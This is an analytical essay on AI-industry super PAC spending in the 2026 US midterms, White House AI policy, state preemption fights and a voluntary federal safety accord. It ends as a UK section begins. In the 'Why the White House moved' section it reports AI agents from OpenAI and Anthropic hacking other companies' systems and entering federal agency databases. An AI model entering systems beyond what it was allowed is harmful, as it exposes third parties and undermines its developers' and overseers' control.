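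The industry encouraged that belief. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) recalls that Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. Nobody knows how many lawmakers voted for it out of fear, since some supported the industry anyway.

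### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

Leading the Future, the AI super PAC whose contractors ran the anonymous accounts, started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. In *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against AI laws*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes the group's plan to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them. Quiroz-Gutierrez also expected the group to counter the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was already a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake.

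Four donors with a stake in AI gave $75 million of the $80.8 million in disclosed contributions to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group had announced a much larger total of over $140 million, which included money raised by its affiliates. Some of the difference may be undisclosed donations to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

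Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. In October it added Building the Future, for candidates who favor data centers. Its advertisements don't have to be about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an American Mission ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China." Voters learned nothing about AI safety from the ad, so it is unlikely to have lowered their opinion of AI safety experts. Other politicians were more likely than voters to know who had paid for it and why.

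Some of the spending was also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Meta set up separate committees for state politics. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), and backed smaller committees called Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. Meta and Google also funded a super PAC for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Meta seems to have spent little of this money at first. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, counted $1.9 million in spending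 by June and listed the $45 million committee as dormant. Even unspent, the $45 million may discourage state legislators who know about it from sponsoring AI bills.

### Whether OpenAI's president speaks for OpenAI

OpenAI says it has never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, and that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) adds that no outside political group "speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

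Congressional offices reportedly don't distinguish much between OpenAI and Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, a policy strategist, has heard them attribute the super PAC's positions to OpenAI. Transformer reported that Shantanu Jain, a researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the company's statement because employees could now show it to congressional staff. Jain would have had little reason to say this if staff had already understood that the two were separate. But this evidence comes from two people who dislike the super PAC's tactics, and nobody appears to have surveyed the offices.

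It would be a fairly reasonable mistake for a congressional office to make. A member of Congress thinking about the next election cares whether the money will be there, and that doesn't depend on the capacity in which someone gave it.

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

Supporters of stricter rules set up their own network in response. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action, a nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs. One supports Democrats, one supports Republicans and one works with both.

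Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads. In April, Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic answered that it had prohibited using the money to influence federal elections from the start. Transformer argued in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future. When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, it said neither gift could be used to influence a candidate's election at any level of government.

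The restriction matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's $40 million can pay for public education, which leaves other donors' money free for elections. Public education can include ads that praise a member of Congress and ask voters to call in support of AI safeguards. Nonprofits of this kind also generally have to keep election work below half of their spending, so each dollar Anthropic pays for education allows almost another dollar of election spending, if someone else supplies it.

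Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026 without having to disclose whose money it was. Anthropic employees gave over $3 million under their own names, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Like Brockman, they gave as individuals, but most people described the money as Anthropic's. Anyone who holds OpenAI responsible for Brockman's gift should probably treat Anthropic the same way.

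The safety side had much less money in reserve. At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank, after giving $20 million to its two party committees. Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million combined, according to filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million in total, but the public can't see how much of that it could spend on elections.

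The gap in spending was smaller, and for a while safety groups had spent more. By late June, they had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while groups like Leading the Future had spent $22 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The safety groups had spent most of their money on one race.

### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that makes the largest AI developers report on safety. In 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan and promised to regulate AI at the federal level too. The super PAC Leading the Future made him its main target.

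Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version of New York's AI law, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains. Before the law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to California's SB 53. Leading the Future later endorsed this weaker version.

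Published totals for the race differ mainly because they count different groups. Rogelberg counts $19 million from safety groups for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him, or $27 million altogether. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for both sides combined because it counts only the two main networks. Citation Needed's trackers show $13.2 million from Public First and $8.2 million from Leading the Future, which add up to nearly the same total as Sledge's.

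The remaining $6 million or so for Bores either came from outside the Public First network or was spending that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* missed. The tracker lists two other committees that supported him. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $1.9 million by early June, and Dream NYC had spent about $580,000. A later Fortune article puts Public First's spending at about $15 million instead of $13.2 million, which would make the remainder smaller.

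Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, on June 23. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% to Bores's 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

### Why the defeat says little about a ceiling

Safety groups spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, and their candidate still lost. One loss is not enough to show that determined opposition will defeat a candidate no matter how much support they have.

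But Lasher also supported AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. He promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, so New York voters were going to elect someone who agreed with much of the experts' advice, whatever they thought of it themselves.

The safety side's advantage in money also mostly disappears once Lasher's supporters are included. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher. Adding the $8 million spent against Bores brings the outside spending that helped Lasher to about $18 million, compared with $19 million for Bores. Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul and from Jerry Nadler, the popular congressman who was retiring from the seat, and most people expected him to win. Bores's four-point loss is therefore not surprising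 enough to need a ceiling to explain it.

Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved. Calvin is not a neutral source, and a candidate with $19 million behind him would probably have risen in the polls anyway. In March, each network had shown Transformer a poll that supported its own account of the race, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* did not establish what effect the ads were having. Measuring that effect would require knowing how Bores would have done, and how much of the $19 million his supporters would have raised, if nobody had attacked him.

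The race is better evidence of whom the industry will punish. Lasher co-sponsored the same bill, and nobody in the AI industry spent heavily to stop him. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the message to politicians was that anyone who *leads* a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. An ambitious legislator could conclude that it's safe to vote for an AI safety bill but dangerous to write one. That could do a lot of harm, because experts can accomplish little without a legislator willing to put their name on a bill and spend a year fighting for it.

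Bores denied that the lesson would last. In his concession speech, he said the "AI oligarchs" had wanted to make people afraid and had "learned just how ready people are to push back" (WYSU, 2026). Some evidence supports him. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, won his state Senate race on the same day after openly criticizing AI super PACs. Public First Action also raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, which its organizers attributed to anger at the attacks. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes Carson's promise that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

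This money also creates a problem for the experts, though. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He made no distinction between the network that wanted stricter rules and the one that wanted looser ones, and much of the press covered the race as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. A lawmaker could now hear "test models before release" as Anthropic's position, even from a researcher unconnected to either company. Spending by the safety side may therefore make lawmakers more willing to act on expert advice but also more suspicious of its source.

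### The November results

Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores.

As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million available. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular AI was and had stepped back. That seems likely, but primaries are also usually a better place to spend, since fewer people vote in them and the winner often keeps the seat for years.

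Its biggest exception was South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. (Other counts range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on when they were made and what they include.) Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, campaigned against the industry's support, calling Graham "Data Center Darline", and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

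Here is how the two networks did in some of the closest races, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost |
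| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First, $857,000 for Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Won |

Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. A Democrat won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the main challenger was an independent. Democrats took control of Congress that night, and *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how wealthy donors with no particular interest in AI also lost badly. Leading the Future had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans over the cycle and $10.3 million supporting Democrats, so it was bound to do badly in a good year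 for Democrats. The Republicans Public First supported also did badly, even though they had the more popular position on AI.

White's headline figure covers the twelve competitive races that had been called by the next morning, in which cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the money spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency spending on a single Ohio race. The total therefore mainly reflects how badly Fairshake did and is a poor measure of the AI groups' results.

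### How super PACs inflate their win rates

CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and two had not yet faced theirs. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's. Both records look like signs of great power, and a lawmaker who hears only the win rates might well be intimidated.

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake's spokesman said that it had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 where the result was in doubt, or 56%, which is hardly better than flipping a coin. If Fairshake had sent small checks to another hundred safe incumbents, its overall rate would have risen to about 96% without changing any result.

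Donors' habits produce the same illusion in politics generally. Christopher Lee, who used to work for the House Democrats' campaign committee, told Fortune (2026) that "the money followed the polling", not the other way around.

Supporting candidates who are likely to win anyway may still earn a super PAC goodwill. Sludge (2026) found that Leading the Future was supporting Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, who had proposed rules for AI in housing, employment and credit. The group may have hoped that Clarke would listen to it when she next worked on a bill. This kind of influence works through gratitude and access, so it wouldn't show up in election results.

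### Does the model fail once voters care?

Piper argued in June that the cryptocurrency model doesn't work for AI. Politicians can give in to the cryptocurrency industry without losing votes because most voters don't think about cryptocurrency. But voters are starting to care a lot about AI, so a politician who gives in to the AI industry could lose more votes than the super PAC's ads would take away. On this view, Leading the Future's strategy depended on AI remaining unimportant to voters.

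Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The result in South Carolina, where AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, fits this well. So do the local ballot measures on data centers, where voters sided against the data centers in 40 of 41 votes on the same day, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

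AI probably didn't decide the June primary, which weakens Piper's explanation. According to polling by Blue Rose Research, AI had gained more importance among voters than any other issue when Piper wrote, but it still ranked only 29th of 39.

The bigger problem is that Fairshake, whose method Leading the Future copied, failed to defeat Brown in 2026 after helping to spend over $64 million against him. It had spent $40 million against him in 2024, when he lost in a state that Trump carried easily. Voters hadn't come to care much about cryptocurrency in the meantime, so their attention to the issue can't explain the failure. A simpler explanation is that Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, and that the money made less difference than Fairshake claimed in either year. If so, the method's reputation rested partly on luck.

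Piper's argument is also about AI in general, but voters' anger in November was mostly about data centers. People who dislike a data center's effect on their electricity bill don't necessarily believe that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The backlash may help safety experts by weakening their opponents, but they would be mistaken to read it as an endorsement.

### Deterrence that leaves no trace

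The super PACs aimed to influence lawmakers, so they may have succeeded even where they lost elections. If a hundred members of Congress had quietly decided not to sponsor an AI safety bill for fear of being targeted, nobody would have spent money against them, and the only public sign would be a bill with fewer sponsors. Leading the Future's $8 million against Bores may therefore have been well spent even if it didn't change any votes in Manhattan.

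Governor Hochul weakened New York's RAISE Act after Leading the Future had started work and named New York as one of its first four states. The prospect of super PAC spending may have deterred her from signing a stronger bill, but she may also have preferred to match California's law or been persuaded by ordinary lobbying. There is no public evidence that the super PAC's money affected her decision.

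The evidence that any deterrence had limits is somewhat better. In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, but by July 2026 Republicans in Congress had tried and failed several times to pass preemption. By then Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, the kind of state law it had once warned against. A group that had really frightened Congress would probably have got more of what it wanted. But preventing a bill from being introduced is easier than passing one, so Congress could have resisted preemption and still been too nervous to write strong rules.

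Researchers could test whether super PACs deter lawmakers from sponsoring AI safety bills by comparing those running again with those retiring, since a super PAC can't do much to someone who is leaving. Suppose that 20% of each group had sponsored such a bill before August 2025, and that a year later the figure was 35% among retiring lawmakers but only 25% among the others. Growing concern about AI would explain the 15-point rise among retiring lawmakers, and the 10-point gap between the groups would be a rough estimate of the deterrent effect. The gap could also reflect other differences, because retiring lawmakers tend to be older and those seeking reelection have many reasons to avoid controversy. Researchers could therefore check whether the gap is wider among lawmakers who could lose a primary, since Leading the Future spent most of its money in primaries, and whether it also appears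 for bills that no super PAC cares about.

So far, most claims that super PACs deter lawmakers have come from people like White and Kovacevich, who understand how these groups operate but are inferring what lawmakers feel. Direct evidence would be more convincing, such as a sponsor withdrawing from a bill days after a call from a super PAC's staff, or an aide's memo advising against a bill because of who would spend money on the next election. Researchers could also survey congressional staff anonymously about whether their office had considered an AI bill and dropped it, and why.

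The new Congress will provide another test. White thinks that Fairshake's losses have given lawmakers much less reason to fear it, and the same should apply to Leading the Future, though it still has just over $20 million. If fear held lawmakers back, some who were silent in 2026 should start sponsoring AI safety bills in 2027. It would be best to look at returning members of the same party, because a Congress with more Democrats would probably produce more such bills anyway.

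## The White House, from dismissal to voluntary commitments

Super PACs frighten lawmakers from outside government, but in 2025 the AI industry also had allies working in the White House. An adviser there can settle a policy question before AI safety experts know it is being considered. The most influential of these allies was David Sacks, who blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex."

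### Sacks's job and his investments

Trump named Sacks, who runs the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, his "AI and Crypto Czar" in December 2024, according to AI Directory. Sacks was a special government employee, a status for temporary advisers who work no more than 130 days a year. In *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced that eight members of Congress were looking into whether he had exceeded that limit. In their letter to Sacks, which Warren's office published, the members noted that special employees get looser ethics rules because their service is meant to be short. A private company is allowed to pay them for time they spend on government work.

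Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can grant waivers, and Sacks received them. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), the government ethics expert Kathleen Clark called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. A New York Times investigation, summarized in Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work*, found that Sacks or his firm had stakes in 438 software and hardware companies that present themselves as AI companies. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025), Sacks replied that the Times had spent months on accusations without evidence, and his lawyers said the newspaper had ignored the ethics guidance.

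Because of these 438 stakes, almost any federal AI policy could affect Sacks's wealth. The number doesn't show how much he stood to gain from any particular decision, since nearly every software company now says it does AI. He might well have given Trump the same advice even if he had owned none of them, because many investors sincerely think regulation slows useful technology.

Exposing Sacks's conflict of interest was unlikely to weaken him much. In the experiments on credibility, readers trusted researchers less when they had just learned about a conflict of interest, but Trump's White House already knew about Sacks's investments and had signed the waivers.

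Sacks has since left the post after reaching the 130-day limit. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Another investor with access was Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported in June that he was leaving.

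### Safety advice in 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety." In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

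The technical work continued under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped write. The plan gave the renamed center the job of evaluating models for national security risks and recommended more research on how models work internally. Experts who could help with testing were therefore still useful to the agencies, even while the president's advisers rejected binding rules. However, the center hasn't had stable leadership. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that its director, Chris Fall, left after three months without a public explanation.

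Sacks was not solely responsible for the change of policy. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order in July 2024, five months before Trump appointed him. But Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump a month before the platform came out, so the investors may have helped Republicans reach this position.

### Congress refuses to override the states

The administration's allies in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate changed the provision so that states that enforced such laws would risk losing some federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision.

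That count overstates the opposition. Hours earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had backed out of a compromise with Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate. Cruz then knew he had lost and voted for removal himself.

Blackburn said she feared that technology companies would exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." Her state has many musicians and a law against using AI to copy their voices. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also objected, mostly to keep their power to protect residents. AI safety groups lobbied against the provision, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an opinion article against it, but catastrophic risk was a small part of the public argument. The provision would probably have failed without the safety experts. They still gained a great deal from its defeat, since a ten-year ban could have stopped California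 from enforcing SB 53.

Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but House leaders gave up in early December.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 to discourage state AI laws. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked Sacks and another adviser to draft a preemption law for Congress, which the administration still needed because a president can't cancel a state law by order.

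Congress hasn't passed a law blocking state AI laws, but the proposals now offer more to opponents. The 2025 moratorium would have given safety experts nothing in return for giving up state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

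By September, Senate negotiators were offering more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Wiener's SB 53 had left out both measures a year earlier. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and negotiators can easily remove the strict parts of a bill before a vote. Even so, supporters of preemption now seem to think they have to accept safety rules to get it, unlike in early 2025.

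### Illinois passes what California dropped

Despite the December order, Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the law, which takes effect in 2027, with audits starting in 2028.

Audits are a good way to compare what the experts have won in different places, because the same idea appears in several proposals.

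| | Outside audit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Every year from 2026 | Would have been binding |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | None | No audit duty |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed in 2026 | Every year from 2028 | Binding |
| White House accord, signed in 2026 | Companies hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary |

Illinois went further than SB 53 on audits within a year, which suggests that opposition had not made SB 53 a firm limit on what states could demand. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, however, so its passage doesn't show that a state can pass audit requirements over the objections of every large developer. Illinois is also a Democratic state whose leaders had little reason to please Trump. Republican legislators such as Doug Fiefia of Utah, whose bill the White House opposed, take a bigger risk when they regulate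 AI.

### An early look at new models

Trump took his first important step toward oversight on June 2, 2026, with an executive order under which the federal government would set up a voluntary arrangement to examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. He also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities. A week earlier, Sacks had called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026).

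The government thus regained some of the visibility into AI companies that it had lost when Trump scrapped Biden's order. It had also started compelling companies to act. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the resulting system as licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

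Safety advocates might have welcomed this, but officials kept the details of the arrangement secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish them. Independent experts can't judge a test without knowing what it involves. An administration can therefore take AI risks more seriously without giving outside experts more influence.

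### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

On September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. He said he was a sufficient guardrail and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy," according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also compared the warnings to those about climate change.

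That comparison could have done the experts lasting harm. In the climate debate, concern about warming followed party leaders' statements more closely than new research, and Trump was now giving Republicans the same kind of cue about AI. But he didn't repeat it consistently enough for anyone to learn much about its effect. On September 29 he had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies and signed a safety accord with them.

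Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to build "robust internal controls," hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that earlier the same day Trump had said the government would not limit AI's development, and Vance had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

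In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence." The task force adopted a charter within two weeks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

In November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the country opposed "any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two November statements are compatible if he accepts guardrails that companies set for themselves.

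On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire its outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a committee of independent directors meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

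### Why the White House moved

The security incidents probably did the most to bring about the accord, because even an official who doubts predictions about superintelligence can be alarmed by an intrusion into a federal database. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported in September that OpenAI agents had also accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

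The promises in the accord fit this explanation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies said they would work to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways." The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the White House again described controls to keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways. If the experts' full list of dangers had persuaded Trump, biological weapons would probably feature just as prominently.

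Public opinion gave him another reason to act before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Republicans were also facing anger about data centers, and Trump promised at the same meeting that technology companies would help local schools or reduce energy costs. But electoral pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the task force set its deadlines a month after Republicans lost the midterms.

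Criminals' use of AI came too late to explain the White House's first steps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dated a marked rise in attacks to September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Trump had signed the order in June. The attacks may have kept the task force busy in the autumn, but the June clearinghouse suggests that officials were already worried about what models could do to software.

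The companies' own wishes explain the accord's form better than its timing. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown, and other chief executives had endorsed ways to pace the most advanced AI. They risked little by accepting internal controls and audits, since no law would punish them for a poor result. They also had excellent access to the president. According to The Straits Times, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual gifts in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. The Brockmans gave it $25 million, as much as they gave to Leading the Future. Nobody has shown that the donations bought the voluntary terms, and Trump already disliked regulation before the donations.

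The remaining possible explanation is the experts' warnings. Coxon's message probably didn't change Trump's mind directly, since he answered it by calling the danger a hoax. But the warnings could still have worked indirectly, by alarming voters and by giving reporters a reason to treat a hacked website as part of a larger problem. Safety experts had said for years that capable agents might act in ways their developers didn't intend. When this happened, they could readily explain it, which was harder for people who had called the risk science fiction.

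### The advice without the advisers

Few signs suggest that the president came to trust the experts themselves. The people at the White House lunch were executives. Clayton's vice chairs on the task force, none of whom comes from AI safety research, are Emil Michael, a former Uber executive now at the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

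The experts' proposals did much better. SB 1047, which Andreessen Horowitz, Google and Meta opposed in 2024, included outside audits. Two years later, the heads of Google and Meta signed a voluntary version at the White House. Trump could turn to audits in September partly because experts had spent years developing and defending the idea. He became somewhat more willing to act on the experts' advice, though he wouldn't credit them for it. This shift seems to owe more to events overtaking their opponents than to the experts persuading him.

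The companies' choice of auditors will be a better measure of the experts' standing than anything Trump has posted. If companies hire independent evaluators who know how models fail, and let them publish their findings, the experts will have gained real influence. But companies could meet the same deadline by hiring a general consulting firm to check only that the paperwork exists.

### Have the opponents won by avoiding a law?

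Critics of the accord can make a strong case against it. The government has no legal way to enforce the accord's terms. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was skeptical of relying so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that reducing the risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the competitive pressures that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. Companies can also point to the accord when they ask Congress not to legislate. Biden's 2023 order was stricter than the accord on disclosure to the government, though models were far less capable then.

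But the opposition would not have needed an accord if it had been getting everything it wanted. In early 2025 its allies were rewriting federal policy and expected Congress to stop the states from regulating AI for a decade. By the end of 2026 the states were still passing laws, the Commerce Department had forced a company to withdraw models, and the president's task force had agreed with six companies on a date for hiring safety auditors. The signatories also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. This wording isn't binding, but it will be awkward for a signatory that later argues against any law on audits.

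On the evidence so far, opponents have been much better at preventing binding federal law than at keeping AI risk off the agenda. But a president who dislikes regulation and fears losing to China might have stopped at voluntary commitments even without lobbying. If a signatory misses a deadline in January and the White House does nothing, supporters of the Senate draft will have a much better argument for putting the same duties into law.

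## Britain and the European Union: lobbying without super PACs

American safety experts face opponents who can threaten a lawmaker's seat, but that threat is much weaker in Britain and the European Union. At Britain's 2024 general election, an outsider could legally spend no more than £700 for or against a candidate in the local campaign, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores alone. Rules in the EU vary by country. France caps campaign spending and bans corporate donations, whereas Germany does neither. But voters don't elect the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, so companies that want to change those laws mostly have to lobby.

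If governments ignored safety experts mainly out of fear of election spending, Britain and the EU should have followed the experts' advice more closely than the United States has. The EU passed a binding law on advanced AI in 2024, but Britain's government promised one the same year and still hasn't introduced it.

### A safety institute inside the British government

In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI." Two months later Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put him in charge of a taskforce with £100 million to study the risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government had changed direction. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the minister Viscount Camrose accepted that the tone of its earlier policy paper had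 perhaps favored innovation at the expense of safety.

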